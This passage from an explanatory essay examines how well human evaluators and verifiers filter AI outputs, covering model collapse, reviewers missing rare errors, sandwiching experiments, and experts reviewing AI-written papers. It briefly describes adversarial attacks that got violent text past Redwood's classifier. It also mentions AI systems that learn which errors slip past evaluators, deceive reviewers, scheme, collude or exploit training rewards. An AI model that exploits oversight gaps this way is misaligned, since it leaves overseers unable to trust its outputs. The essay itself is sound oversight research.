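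Mixing real images with the selected ones kept the classes roughly balanced while the average reward still rose for a time. However, the mathematical guarantee limits how far the model can drift from the real data only when selected outputs make up less than 1/K of the training set, where K is the number of outputs curators choose among. If they choose among four, that is less than a quarter. Real data may also not protect against deliberate sabotage. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that adding a limited amount of real data to CIFAR-10 training failed to defend against curators who were trying to misdirect the model.

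### Early gains and the verifier's own mistakes

In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a verifier with mistaken beliefs about a question that has a correct answer, whereas Ferbach and colleagues' curators have preferences, which need not be true or false. Yi, Liu and colleagues also criticized Feng and colleagues' theory for treating errors as random noise on labels, when a model's errors come from what it has learned.

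Their setting is linear regression, which predicts a number y from a list of features x by giving each feature a weight. The correct weights are θ\*, and the verifier's own estimate of them, which Yi and colleagues call its knowledge center, is θc. The verifier accepts an example if:

|y − x·θc| ≤ r‖x‖ + σc

The left side is the distance between the example's answer and the one the verifier would have given. On the right, ‖x‖ is the length of the feature list treated as a vector, r controls how strict the verifier is, and σc allows for random variation. The verifier gives the model being trained only a pass or fail for each example.

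One round of filtering has two effects. It removes some of the random error that the model picked up from its small original dataset, and it pulls the model's weights toward the verifier's. The model improves if the first effect is larger. Over many rounds the pull wins, as the following bound shows:

E‖θk − θc‖² ≤ ρ^(2k) E‖θ0 − θc‖² + dσ² Σ ρ^(2(k−j)−1)/nj

The left side is the average squared distance between the model's weights after k rounds, θk, and the verifier's. The first term on the right shrinks every round because ρ is less than 1. The second term comes from random variation in the training examples. In it, d is the number of weights, σ² is the variance of the noise, nj is the number of accepted examples per direction in round j, and the sum runs from j = 0 to k − 1. If the number of accepted examples keeps growing, the second term also approaches zero and the model's weights converge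 to the verifier's, whether or not the verifier's are correct.

An unbiased verifier therefore leads the model to the truth. A slightly biased one produces early gains that level off or partly reverse, and a heavily biased one makes the model worse than it was at the start. Stricter filtering only gets the model to the same result sooner, so telling evaluators to be more demanding won't correct a false belief they share, such as the one that led all 12 of Dong and colleagues' experts to accept a wrong account of when DNA replicates.

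Yi and colleagues tested the predictions on images of handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on 500 real digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own images. A verifier kept the most realistic 10% for each digit. With the best verifier, which was trained on 60,000 real images, quality rose quickly and then levelled off. The generator's final FID, which measures distance from real images (lower is better), was 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 images. Retraining without a filter badly degraded the images, and with weak verifiers quality levelled off early or even declined.

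Most of that improvement came from information the verifier had and the generator lacked. Human evaluators can also supply such information when they know more than the model. But the verifier also tended to reject the kinds of digit that were hard for the generator to draw, which limited the variety of what the generator learned.

In a language experiment, the team retrained SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model, for 15 rounds on the one-eighth of its news summaries that best matched human-written ones. Its score rose and then leveled off. Without filtering, the score fluctuated around its starting value, which suggests that unfiltered retraining doesn't always cause a dramatic collapse, at least over 15 rounds of this task.

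The number of accepted examples also matters. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) proved in *Spend Wisely* that if every round uses the same number, n, then however many rounds the model trains for, it has at least a one-in-four chance of falling short of the best attainable reward by at least an amount proportional to 1/√n. Increasing the number each round removes this limit. In experiments on image denoising and mathematics problems, growing batches consistently beat constant ones. If people have to approve every example, growing batches give them more to review each round. A batch that starts at 10,000 and doubles each round reaches 320,000 by the sixth.

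### Why stricter checking can backfire

Even a verifier that never makes a mistake can choose a poor training set. In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, Sheen and Zhou (2026) considered a regression model that learns d weights from n real examples. Its predictions are typically off by about √(d/n). The model then answers m new questions, with random noise of typical size σ added to each answer. The verifier knows the true answers and accepts any answer within δ of the truth.

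If the verifier accepts everything, retraining leaves the original squared error at about d/n and adds noise of about dσ²/m. With filtering, the result depends on the relative sizes of the threshold δ, the random variation σ and the model's original error √(d/n). The table shows how much of the original model's error remains after retraining updates all its weights, leaving out constant factors.

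| Conditions | Surviving error |
|---|---|
| Threshold larger than the model's error | (d/n) × (δ/σ)⁴, or d/n if δ exceeds σ |
| Threshold smaller than the model's error, variation larger than it | (d/n) × (δ/σ)⁴ |
| Variation larger than the threshold but smaller than the model's error | (d/n) × (δ/σ)⁴, but with fewer and less varied accepted examples |
| Variation smaller than the threshold, threshold smaller than the model's error | d/n, so no improvement |

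Only the last row is surprising. If the model's answers hardly vary, an answer can pass a strict check only when the model was already nearly right. The accepted answers are then to questions the model could answer anyway, so training on them teaches it little. With more variation, some answers to difficult questions are nearly right by luck, and the verifier can select them, but too much variation makes most answers useless.

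A tighter threshold also leaves fewer examples. When retraining updates only some of the weights, as some forms of fine-tuning do to save compute, the error can fall and then rise as the threshold tightens. Sheen and Zhou found a similar pattern with real data. They trained a model on 2,048 pairs of sentences to predict how similar people would judge them on a scale from 0 to 5, then generated 32,000 new scores and accepted those close enough to an existing human score. Test error was lowest at an intermediate threshold and an intermediate amount of variation. The human scores were noisy, so this experiment lacked the perfect verifier that the theory assumes.

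Repeated rounds can reduce error quickly if the threshold δ is small enough relative to the variation σ and each round has enough examples. The contribution of the initial squared error then shrinks by a factor of at least 4.5 × (σ/δ)⁴ per round, until only sampling noise of around dδσ/m remains. With a loose threshold, reducing the initial error by a fixed proportion can take a number of rounds proportional to (δ/σ)². These results assume a verifier that knows the truth, so they don't apply to errors that evaluators can't recognize.

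### From regression to language models

These experiments all used classifiers, reference answers or formulas, rather than people, to decide which outputs to keep. They therefore show how a filter of known quality affects a model, but not how well human evaluators judge the outputs that matter.

A regression model also has one set of correct weights, whereas Yi and colleagues acknowledge that language may have no single "true model". Two good answers to a medical question can differ in length, emphasis and caution. The exact breakdown points and rates of convergence are unlikely to carry over to such tasks. Feng and colleagues' sudden switch from perfect to completely wrong depends on having two classes and unlimited data.

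Large language models also generalize, which could make the odds arithmetic wrong in either direction. Rejecting one invented citation may make a model less likely to invent others, including some that evaluators would have missed. Accepting a false claim could likewise affect answers to related questions. The arithmetic also covers only training on accepted outputs, while RLHF uses rejected ones too. For example, InstructGPT's odds of making up information were more than 60% lower than GPT-3's, while a single pass with c at 44% and f at 10% would cut the odds by 38%. Human-written examples also contributed to InstructGPT's improvement, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of rejected outputs.

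The more general results are more likely to hold because they depend less on the form of the mathematical model. A filter improves the accepted outputs only by separating good ones from bad, so more rounds don't help if evaluators never tell the two apart. For errors that evaluators do recognize, even a low catch rate can be useful if it stays steady across rounds. The arithmetic uses a fixed rate for each type of error, but the actual rate may fall as bad outputs become rarer or as the AI learns which errors get past its evaluators.

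## What changes for evaluators as bad outputs become rarer?

As a model improves, evaluators catch fewer errors for the same amount of reading, even if they stay just as good at judging. Suppose they perform as well as Dong and colleagues' experts, who caught 44% of planted errors (c) and wrongly rejected 10% of sound scores (f). If a share p of outputs is bad, each review catches an error with probability pc, so evaluators need an average of 1/(pc) reviews to catch one error. The share of rejections that are correct is pc / [pc + (1 − p)f].

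| Error rate (p) | Reviews per caught error | Share of rejected outputs that are bad | Good outputs rejected per caught error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8 | 65% | 0.5 |
| 10% | 23 | 33% | 2 |
| 1% | 230 | 4% | 23 |
| 0.1% | 2,300 | 0.4% | 230 |
| 0.01% | 23,000 | 0.04% | 2,300 |

The filter multiplies the odds of a bad output by 0.62 in every row, but there are fewer bad outputs to remove as the error rate falls. At an error rate of 1%, evaluators who read 1,000 outputs catch four or five of the ten bad ones and reject 99 good ones. The bad share of the outputs they keep is 0.62%, down from 1% before filtering.

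If developers delete the rejected outputs, losing 99 good ones may not matter, since the model can write more. Wrong rejections matter more in reinforcement learning, where rejected outputs get low scores, because about 96% of the outputs that training discouraged would be good. If the wrongly rejected outputs had something in common, such as an unusual style, a reward model trained on the evaluators' labels could learn to penalize that style more than the errors.

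For half of all rejections to be correct when 1% of outputs are bad, evaluators could wrongly reject no more than about 0.4% of good outputs. If a second evaluator must confirm each rejection, and the two make unrelated mistakes, the share of rejections that are correct rises from 4% to 16%, but together they catch only 19% of the bad outputs.

### Showing that errors are rare

Evaluators also need to read more outputs to establish that a model rarely makes errors. If a share p of outputs is bad, the chance that n randomly chosen outputs are all good is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, because ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p. So if a perfect evaluator finds nothing wrong in n outputs, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

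Supporting a claim that fewer than 1 output in 10,000 is bad takes about 30,000 reviews that find no bad outputs. An evaluator who catches only 44% of bad outputs would need about 68,000 reviews, because the upper bound on the rate of bad outputs becomes 3/(nc), where n is the number of reviews and c is the fraction of bad outputs caught. If that evaluator also rejects 10% of good outputs, somebody would have to confirm that about 6,800 rejections were false alarms before concluding that the reviews had found no bad outputs.

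The rule also assumes that the sample resembles the outputs people will get from the model and that the catch rate is known. If evaluators can't recognize a type of error, no number of clean reviews can show that it is rare. When developers change the model, they can't assume the old result still holds.

### Redwood's injury filter

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tried to build a filter that would almost never fail. Daniel Ziegler, the paper's lead author, had also led the 2019 GPT-2 experiments. The team had a language model add a sentence to three-sentence story excerpts, and trained a classifier to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. They chose injuries because ordinary readers can recognize them fairly easily.

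To test four versions of the classifier, the team collected 100,033 random snippets, each an excerpt and its continuation. Two people labeled each snippet, and a third settled disagreements. They marked 2,447 snippets, or 2.4%, as injurious, and each version of the classifier missed only two or three of these. More than 200,000 human judgements were therefore too few to show which version was best. Even for a single version, two misses are consistent with a long-run average of anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 misses per sample of this size.

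To achieve this, the classifiers also rejected about a quarter of the harmless snippets, so roughly nine out of ten rejections were false alarms. Human raters still found the filtered continuations almost as good as unfiltered ones. They chose the filtered version about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

The team also had contractors look for failures by writing injurious snippets that the classifier would accept as safe, then retrained the classifier on them, a method called adversarial training. A later version of the contractors' software highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements. Without this help, contractors took an average of 20 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 44 minutes after adversarial training. With it, the averages were 13 and 26 minutes.

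Deliberate search was much faster than reading at random. At two misses per 100,033 snippets, a random reader would have to read about 50,000 snippets to find each failure, which would take nearly 140 hours even at ten seconds each. The comparison is inexact because the contractors were attacking a more lenient version of the filter. They could also write any text, including sentences the model might never produce, and many of their examples were borderline. Deliberate search can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens.

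Redwood later said that its first public account of the project had been too positive. After publication, one of its researchers spent about 40 minutes using the software to write a grossly violent passage that passed even the strict filter. The team suspected that adversarial training had partly taught the classifier to recognize the contractors' habits. It then moved on to simpler tasks that a program could check. The classifier had only 304 million parameters, so a current model would probably recognize many of the injuries it missed. Measuring very rare failures by random sampling would still require many samples.

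### People miss more of what they rarely see

The calculations so far assume that evaluators catch the same share of bad outputs however rare they become. Research on visual search gives reason to doubt this. In an example that the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe drew from laboratory experiments, a typical person searching X-rays for 20 bags containing weapons misses about four when the pile holds 40 X-rays, but eight or nine when it holds 1,000 (WBUR, 2011).

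People miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts later studies that found the effect in searches for letters, driving hazards and signs of disease in medical images.

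People may miss rare targets because they become worse at telling targets from other things, or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. To separate the two explanations, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared performance when targets appeared in 1–30% of trials and when they appeared in 40–60%. People demanded much more evidence when targets were rare, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change.

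If evaluators responded to rare errors in the same way, they would catch fewer bad outputs but also reject fewer good ones. The table shows what could happen at an error rate of 1%. It uses a standard model from signal detection theory, which holds constant the evaluator's ability to tell good outputs from bad and varies only how much evidence they need before rejecting an output.

| Evaluator's response to rare errors | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Reviews per caught error | Share of rejections that are correct | Bad share of what passes |
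|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects less readily | 18% | 2% | 560 | 8% | 0.84% |
| No change | 44% | 10% | 230 | 4% | 0.62% |
| Rejects more readily | 61% | 20% | 160 | 3% | 0.49% |

When bad outputs are rare, it can make sense for evaluators to reject less readily, since doing so makes a larger share of their rejections correct. But this is the wrong adjustment if missing a bad output does far more harm than rejecting a good one.

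The outcome in the last row is plausible. Caruso and colleagues found a larger low-prevalence effect when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. They also describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without such feedback and began to include borderline cases in a category as it became rarer. Evaluators who rarely learn whether their judgements were correct might similarly start rejecting outputs they would once have accepted.

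The size of the effect is also uncertain. The larger, more precise studies in the meta-analysis found the smallest shifts, which may mean that small studies with striking results were more likely to be published. Most of the low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2–5% of trials, and few had them in less than 1%, so there is the least evidence about very rare targets.

One exception is a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rare items may also have been harder to see, but that probably isn't the whole explanation, because *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), the paper behind these figures, found that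 detection fell steadily with the logarithm of an item's frequency. Since the frequencies are for individual items, evaluators might have similar trouble with a model that makes many different kinds of mistake, each very rare.

Professional training doesn't seem to remove the effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found it in people who had just trained to screen bags, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. Professionals also look for very rare targets. Screening mammography finds only three or four cancers per 1,000 women in North America, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

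Inattention may explain many of the misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people on searches in which targets appeared either 10% or 50% of the time. They attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. People may also get used to giving the same answer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that some observers respond "absent" too quickly out of habit.

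The effect has been hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier project that tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. The only one that helped was giving people short bursts of trials with common targets and feedback, but this also increased false alarms. A developer could try something similar by occasionally giving evaluators a batch with many known bad outputs. In breast screening, however, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known positive cases did not improve detection over having two people read each image.

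### Does the effect carry over to text?

The closest evidence on text comes from email. In *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), participants received 300 emails each, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Sawyer and Hancock use the term "prevalence paradox" for this effect, in which people become more likely to miss the remaining attacks as automatic filters remove more of them. At the 1% rate, though, each person saw only about three attacks, so the study can't measure an individual's miss rate precisely.

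*The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load in the Recognition of Phishing Emails* used equal numbers of phishing and legitimate emails, and says that realistic rates of phishing are hard to achieve in experiments because people would have to read so much.

Literature searches found no experiment in which people judged AI outputs while researchers varied the error rate. Dong and colleagues' study doesn't show how people handle rare errors, because its planted errors were common. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which the experimenter could set the error rate, but the reviewer was an AI model. The reviewer checked financial summaries written by another model and could look up individual figures in company accounts. According to the paper, the test is not direct evidence about people.

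The effect may be smaller in some kinds of AI evaluation. An evaluator who compares two answers has to choose one, so they can't default to "nothing wrong". Evaluators also usually read at their own pace, and they may not receive the immediate feedback that seems to strengthen the effect. But they can still lose concentration after hundreds of good answers, and comparing answers won't help them find an error they never look for.

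### When fewer errors outweigh worse reviewing

Lower error rates make reviewing less efficient, but they also leave fewer errors to miss. If evaluators review N outputs, the number of bad ones they accept is:

accepted bad outputs = N × p × (1 − c)

In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's experiment, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% as targets became rarer. But because there were fewer targets to miss, the number of misses per 1,000 images fell from 35 when half the images had a target to 16 when a tenth did, and to 3 when one in a hundred did.

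The higher evaluators' catch rate is to begin with, the more damage a fall in it can do. Evaluators who catch 44% of bad outputs already miss 56%, so even if they caught none, the number of bad outputs accepted would rise by a factor of at most 1.8. If the total number of outputs stays the same, a drop of more than 44% in the error rate would outweigh that rise. For evaluators who start with a catch rate of 93%, misses could increase up to 14-fold.

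However, the number of outputs may change. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which argues against the idea that accurate models need less supervision, gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because of AI-assisted development, while better screening halves its error rate. Harmful approvals then rise by half, because 3 × ½ = 1.5.

Larger drops in the share of bad outputs leave more room for the total number of outputs to grow. Suppose evaluators review 100,000 outputs, of which 10% are bad, and catch 44% of the bad ones. They accept 5,600 bad outputs. If the share of bad outputs falls to 1% and the catch rate drops to 18%, they accept about 820. The number of outputs could then grow almost sevenfold before evaluators accepted as many bad ones as they did at the start.

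For training, the share of accepted outputs that are bad usually matters more than their number. In this example, that share drops from 6.5% to 0.84% as the false-alarm rate falls from 10% to 2%, however many outputs the model writes. When people act on the outputs, the total number of bad ones matters, and so does the harm each error causes. A tenfold fall in the error rate does little to reduce harm if it mostly removes misspellings and leaves wrong doses of medicine.

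## Do evaluators catch fewer errors when the model knows more than they do?

An evaluator doesn't always need to know as much as the model, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 may take dozens of attempts, but checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. Similarly, a model can search a 300-page report for the sentence that settles a question, and the evaluator only has to turn to that page.

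This advantage depends on having something to check the answer against, such as the rules of arithmetic or the report itself. It shrinks when the answer requires knowledge the evaluator lacks and can't look up in time. For example, if a model claims two drugs are safe to take together, an evaluator who knows no pharmacology may have to research the question almost as thoroughly as if the model had not answered.

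Checking an answer can even be harder than producing one. To show that a program is wrong, an evaluator may have to find the one unusual input on which it fails, while a good programmer might write a correct version without ever thinking of that input. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Sinha and colleagues in which language models often failed to refute subtly incorrect programs, even for problems they could solve themselves.

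### An unreliable assistant that helped

It is hard to test whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do, because somebody has to know the right answers. One solution is sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The model knows more than the participants but less than a group of experts, and researchers later use the experts' answers to check how well the participants did.

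Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version at Anthropic, using answer keys instead of experts. One group of participants answered four-option exam questions, many of them on specialist subjects. Another group had five minutes to answer questions about a story of roughly 5,000 words, too little time to read it all. Participants could question a chat model however they liked, and they knew it often made mistakes.

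| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method tested | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored much higher than either the model alone or people working unaided. On the story questions, participants could check the model's work against the text by asking it for a quotation that contained the answer, or by searching the story for a distinctive term it had mentioned, such as "radium gun". They found the model less reliable on questions of interpretation, which no single passage could settle.

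The exam questions came with no text to consult, so participants looked for inconsistencies in the model's answers. They asked about each option separately, clearing the conversation in between so that the model couldn't repeat itself. They learned to trust its isolated facts more than its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning, but they still sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible. The group's weighted vote reached the highest possible confidence on 84 of the 100 exam questions, and it was wrong on 19% of those.

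The experiment was small and in some ways favourable to the participants. Each group had five people, and the researchers excluded the best performer from each because those two did better unaided than the model. Sandwiching requires a model that knows more than the participants, but Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusions make it harder to see cases where the model's help is useless. Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, which evaluators usually can't do when nobody knows it. This probably mattered little, because participants' accuracy with the model rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work.

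### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

People could have achieved much of this gain without ever finding a flaw in the model's reasoning. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the conversations and found that participants did worse on exam questions when they talked to the model for longer. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a correct answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. In a second dataset from the same researchers, the gap was larger, at 3.6 versus 5.8 messages.

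Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants often answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. The conversation lengths are only weak evidence for this, because hard questions probably led to both longer conversations and more mistakes. But a simple calculation shows that the strategy could account for the result. If people know the answers to a share k of the questions and guess among four options on the rest, their unaided accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 57.2% would mean that they knew about 43% of the answers. If they then copied the model on every other question, their accuracy would be:

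k + (1 − k)m

Here m is the model's accuracy. With m at 57.2%, the result is 75.6%, almost exactly the 75.4% that Bowman and colleagues observed. The match is this close partly by luck, since the calculation assumes that people can tell which answers they know and that the model is equally accurate on the questions they know and the ones they don't. The same calculation for the story questions gives 72%, about five points below the observed score. The difference may be because people could check the text. For the story questions, the reanalysis found no link between longer conversations and wrong answers.

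Someone who follows this strategy catches only the model's errors on questions they could have answered alone, so the catch rate depends on which questions the model gets wrong. Suppose people know the answers to 430 of 1,000 questions. If the model's errors are spread evenly, people catch 43% of them, however accurate the model is. Now suppose a better model is wrong on only 1% of the questions people know, but on 15% of the others. It makes about 90 errors, and people catch about four of them, or 5%. The catch rate falls even though people judge as well as before, because few of the model's errors are now on questions they can answer.

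Errors probably shift this way to some extent, because models learn from human writing, which covers common knowledge far more thoroughly than specialist knowledge. The conference version of Recchia and colleagues' paper, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), concludes that the strategy stops providing meaningful oversight as models become more capable. An evaluator with unusual knowledge can delay this, but only in their own subject.

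### Questions that participants could not answer alone

Recchia and colleagues next ran an experiment in which participants' own knowledge would be of little use. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four two-choice questions. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-3.5, when asked directly, had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly. Participants knew only that the model was right most of the time. They gave a first answer, questioned the model without consulting any other source, and then answered again. The instructions recommended the techniques that had seemed to help Bowman and colleagues' participants.

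Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, but they would have done better to copy the model's direct answers, which were right 75% of the time. On average, they became more confident in wrong answers as well as right ones, but they could partly tell the two apart. Talking to the model typically multiplied the odds they assigned to its answer by about 4.5 when that answer was right and by 2.2 when it was wrong.

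Half of the participants first read two arguments written by a model, one for each possible answer. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned statistical tests found no overall benefit. Participants who had read the arguments moved less toward the model's answer and did better on the questions it had got wrong. This is encouraging because those are the errors evaluators most need to catch, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. Telling participants about a possible £6 bonus made no detectable difference.

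These participants could still be useful as a filter even though they scored lower than the model. They chose the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong, a catch rate (c) of about 38%. Their overall score implies that they rejected about 18% of the model's right answers, the false-alarm rate (f). Keeping only the answers they accepted would have reduced the share of wrong answers in the training data from 25% to about 20%.

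The two results fit together because replacing an answer is riskier than discarding it. With two options, rejecting the model's answer means choosing the other one, so a person and a model together are right with probability:

m(1 − f) + (1 − m)c

Suppose people reject a share c of the model's wrong answers and a share f of its right ones. Correcting the answers they reject can raise accuracy above the model's own, m, only if c/f is greater than m/(1 − m). When the model is right 75% of the time, people must be more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, and when it is right 95% of the time, more than 19 times as likely. Removing rejected answers from training data improves the data as long as c is greater than f. People can therefore make a good model's answers worse by correcting them and still slightly improve a training set by removing the ones they doubt.

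Even a 38% catch rate may overstate how well participants detected errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, GPT-3.5 argued for the correct answer during the conversation, although its earlier direct answer had been wrong. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or pieced together useful information from several questions. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model whose mistaken beliefs are consistent, or one that is good at deceiving people.

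### Research that made people more confident in wrong answers

Participants in the first experiment spent a median of about seven minutes on each question and had no outside sources. In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each answered 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, they saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using AI. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4.

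The lists did not help. People who received them got 73% of the questions right, compared with 74% for those who didn't. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so this tested mediocre guidance.

More worryingly, participants in both groups became, on average, more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. This also happened among the later participants, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements. A legal argument, for example, may describe a rule accurately and then misapply it. Someone who looks up the rule will see that the description is accurate, and may wrongly become more confident in the conclusion.

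Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, but the experiment can't rule out others. The questions were difficult, and what people found online might have misled them even if they had never seen the model's answer. A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer and got 73% right, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two got about 90% and 88% right, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two others scored below 60%. The group was too small, and the researchers didn't assign people to it at random, so its results can't show that seeing the model's answer held good researchers back. The results do show that at least some people could answer most of these questions through their own research.

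Recchia and colleagues caution that their null results apply only to the simple methods and settings they tested. The results are weak evidence about the promise of scalable oversight, the wider effort to help people judge outputs they couldn't judge reliably unaided. All the questions had two possible answers, and participants may have varied in how hard they tried. Methods in which models debate or criticize answers might do better. The models in the study were also far weaker than today's, which probably made some of their mistakes easier to expose.

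### When a person and an AI do worse than the AI alone

Other research suggests that the first experiment's result was not unusual. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two working alone, whether that was the person or the AI.

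The outcome depended heavily on which of the two was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the contrast with two tasks from a single study, in which the AI was equally accurate on both:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
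| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at recognizing when to trust their own judgement over the AI's. In the bird task, people could often see that the AI was wrong. In the hotel task, they were barely better than chance, so they had little basis for deciding when to overrule it.

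In more than 95% of the systems studied, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. This partly resembles evaluation, but most of the experiments measured the quality of the final decisions, not how many of the AI's errors people caught. As the earlier calculation shows, a filter can still do some good even when accuracy falls.

The pattern also holds for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by Vaccaro and colleagues, used AI agents to find studies and extract 1,955 measurements from 420 papers. People again did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the measurements included the AI working alone, and in those, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35). This estimate is more negative than the 2024 one, but the margins of error overlap, so it doesn't show that people have become a greater hindrance.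 The agents may also have missed studies or misread results, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

Two findings suggest how evaluators might do better. In *AutoAnalysis*, human–AI combinations performed better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the comparison can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzed the studies behind the 2024 result and found tentative evidence that combinations performed better when people learned whether their decisions had been right. In studies that gave people both the AI's explanations and this feedback, combinations tended to outperform the better of the person or the AI alone, while in studies that gave only explanations, they tended to do worse. If feedback is what makes explanations useful,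 they will help evaluators least on questions that nobody can yet answer, because nobody can tell evaluators afterwards whether they were right to be convinced.

### Experts who had already done the work

People can still judge advanced AI output when they know the subject better than the model does. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two human-written research papers that were not yet public. Each agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing power to produce a paper good enough for a leading machine-learning conference. For each paper, a researcher who had helped write the human version then reviewed the agent's version.

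Both reviewers rejected the papers they read, giving scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rating their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. The agents had handled the engineering without help, running hundreds of experiments and fixing faults in their computing environment. But they had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and drawn conclusions that the evidence did not support. One agent tried a few ways of using a model's internal signals to detect a certain change in data. When they failed, it concluded that no such signals would work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". The papers were also dense and hard to follow, but the reviewers still found their main weaknesses.

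The agents also had access to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections. But the AI reviewers mixed the most serious objections with minor complaints, and the agents responded mainly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. The human experts identified which faults undermined the whole paper, which is much more useful feedback than a list of possible problems.

The study is limited evidence about catch rates. It had only two main papers, both clearly bad, so we can't tell from it whether the experts would have missed a subtle error or rejected good work. The experts also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found similar faults, so the failures are less likely to be peculiar to one system.

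The reviewers had also spent months answering the same questions themselves, an advantage that evaluators will often lack. This meant they could judge the papers even if checking the work was no easier than producing it. They also took days to review each paper. Ordinary peer review has neither the months of prior work nor the days of checking, and its verdicts are much less consistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments by the NeurIPS conference in which two committees judged the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. When a model produces research on a question that no person has answered, its reviewers may be more like those committees than like reviewers who have already done the research themselves.

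### How far developers still rely on people

In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak wrote that models have arguably passed the level at which reliable, scalable human supervision could make them safe. Yet he thinks their alignment (how well their behaviour matches what people intend) is still improving. If human judgement set a firm limit on what training could achieve, he would have expected that progress to level off as RLHF "runs out of steam".

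Barak's explanation is that models don't show very significant scheming or collusion, so developers can use some models to monitor others. He describes the essay as an overview of his intuitions and its graphs as fake, so it doesn't measure how much human review still contributes. He thinks alignment isn't improving quickly enough to match the growing stakes of using more capable models, and that dishonesty and the exploitation of flaws in training rewards are still unsolved.

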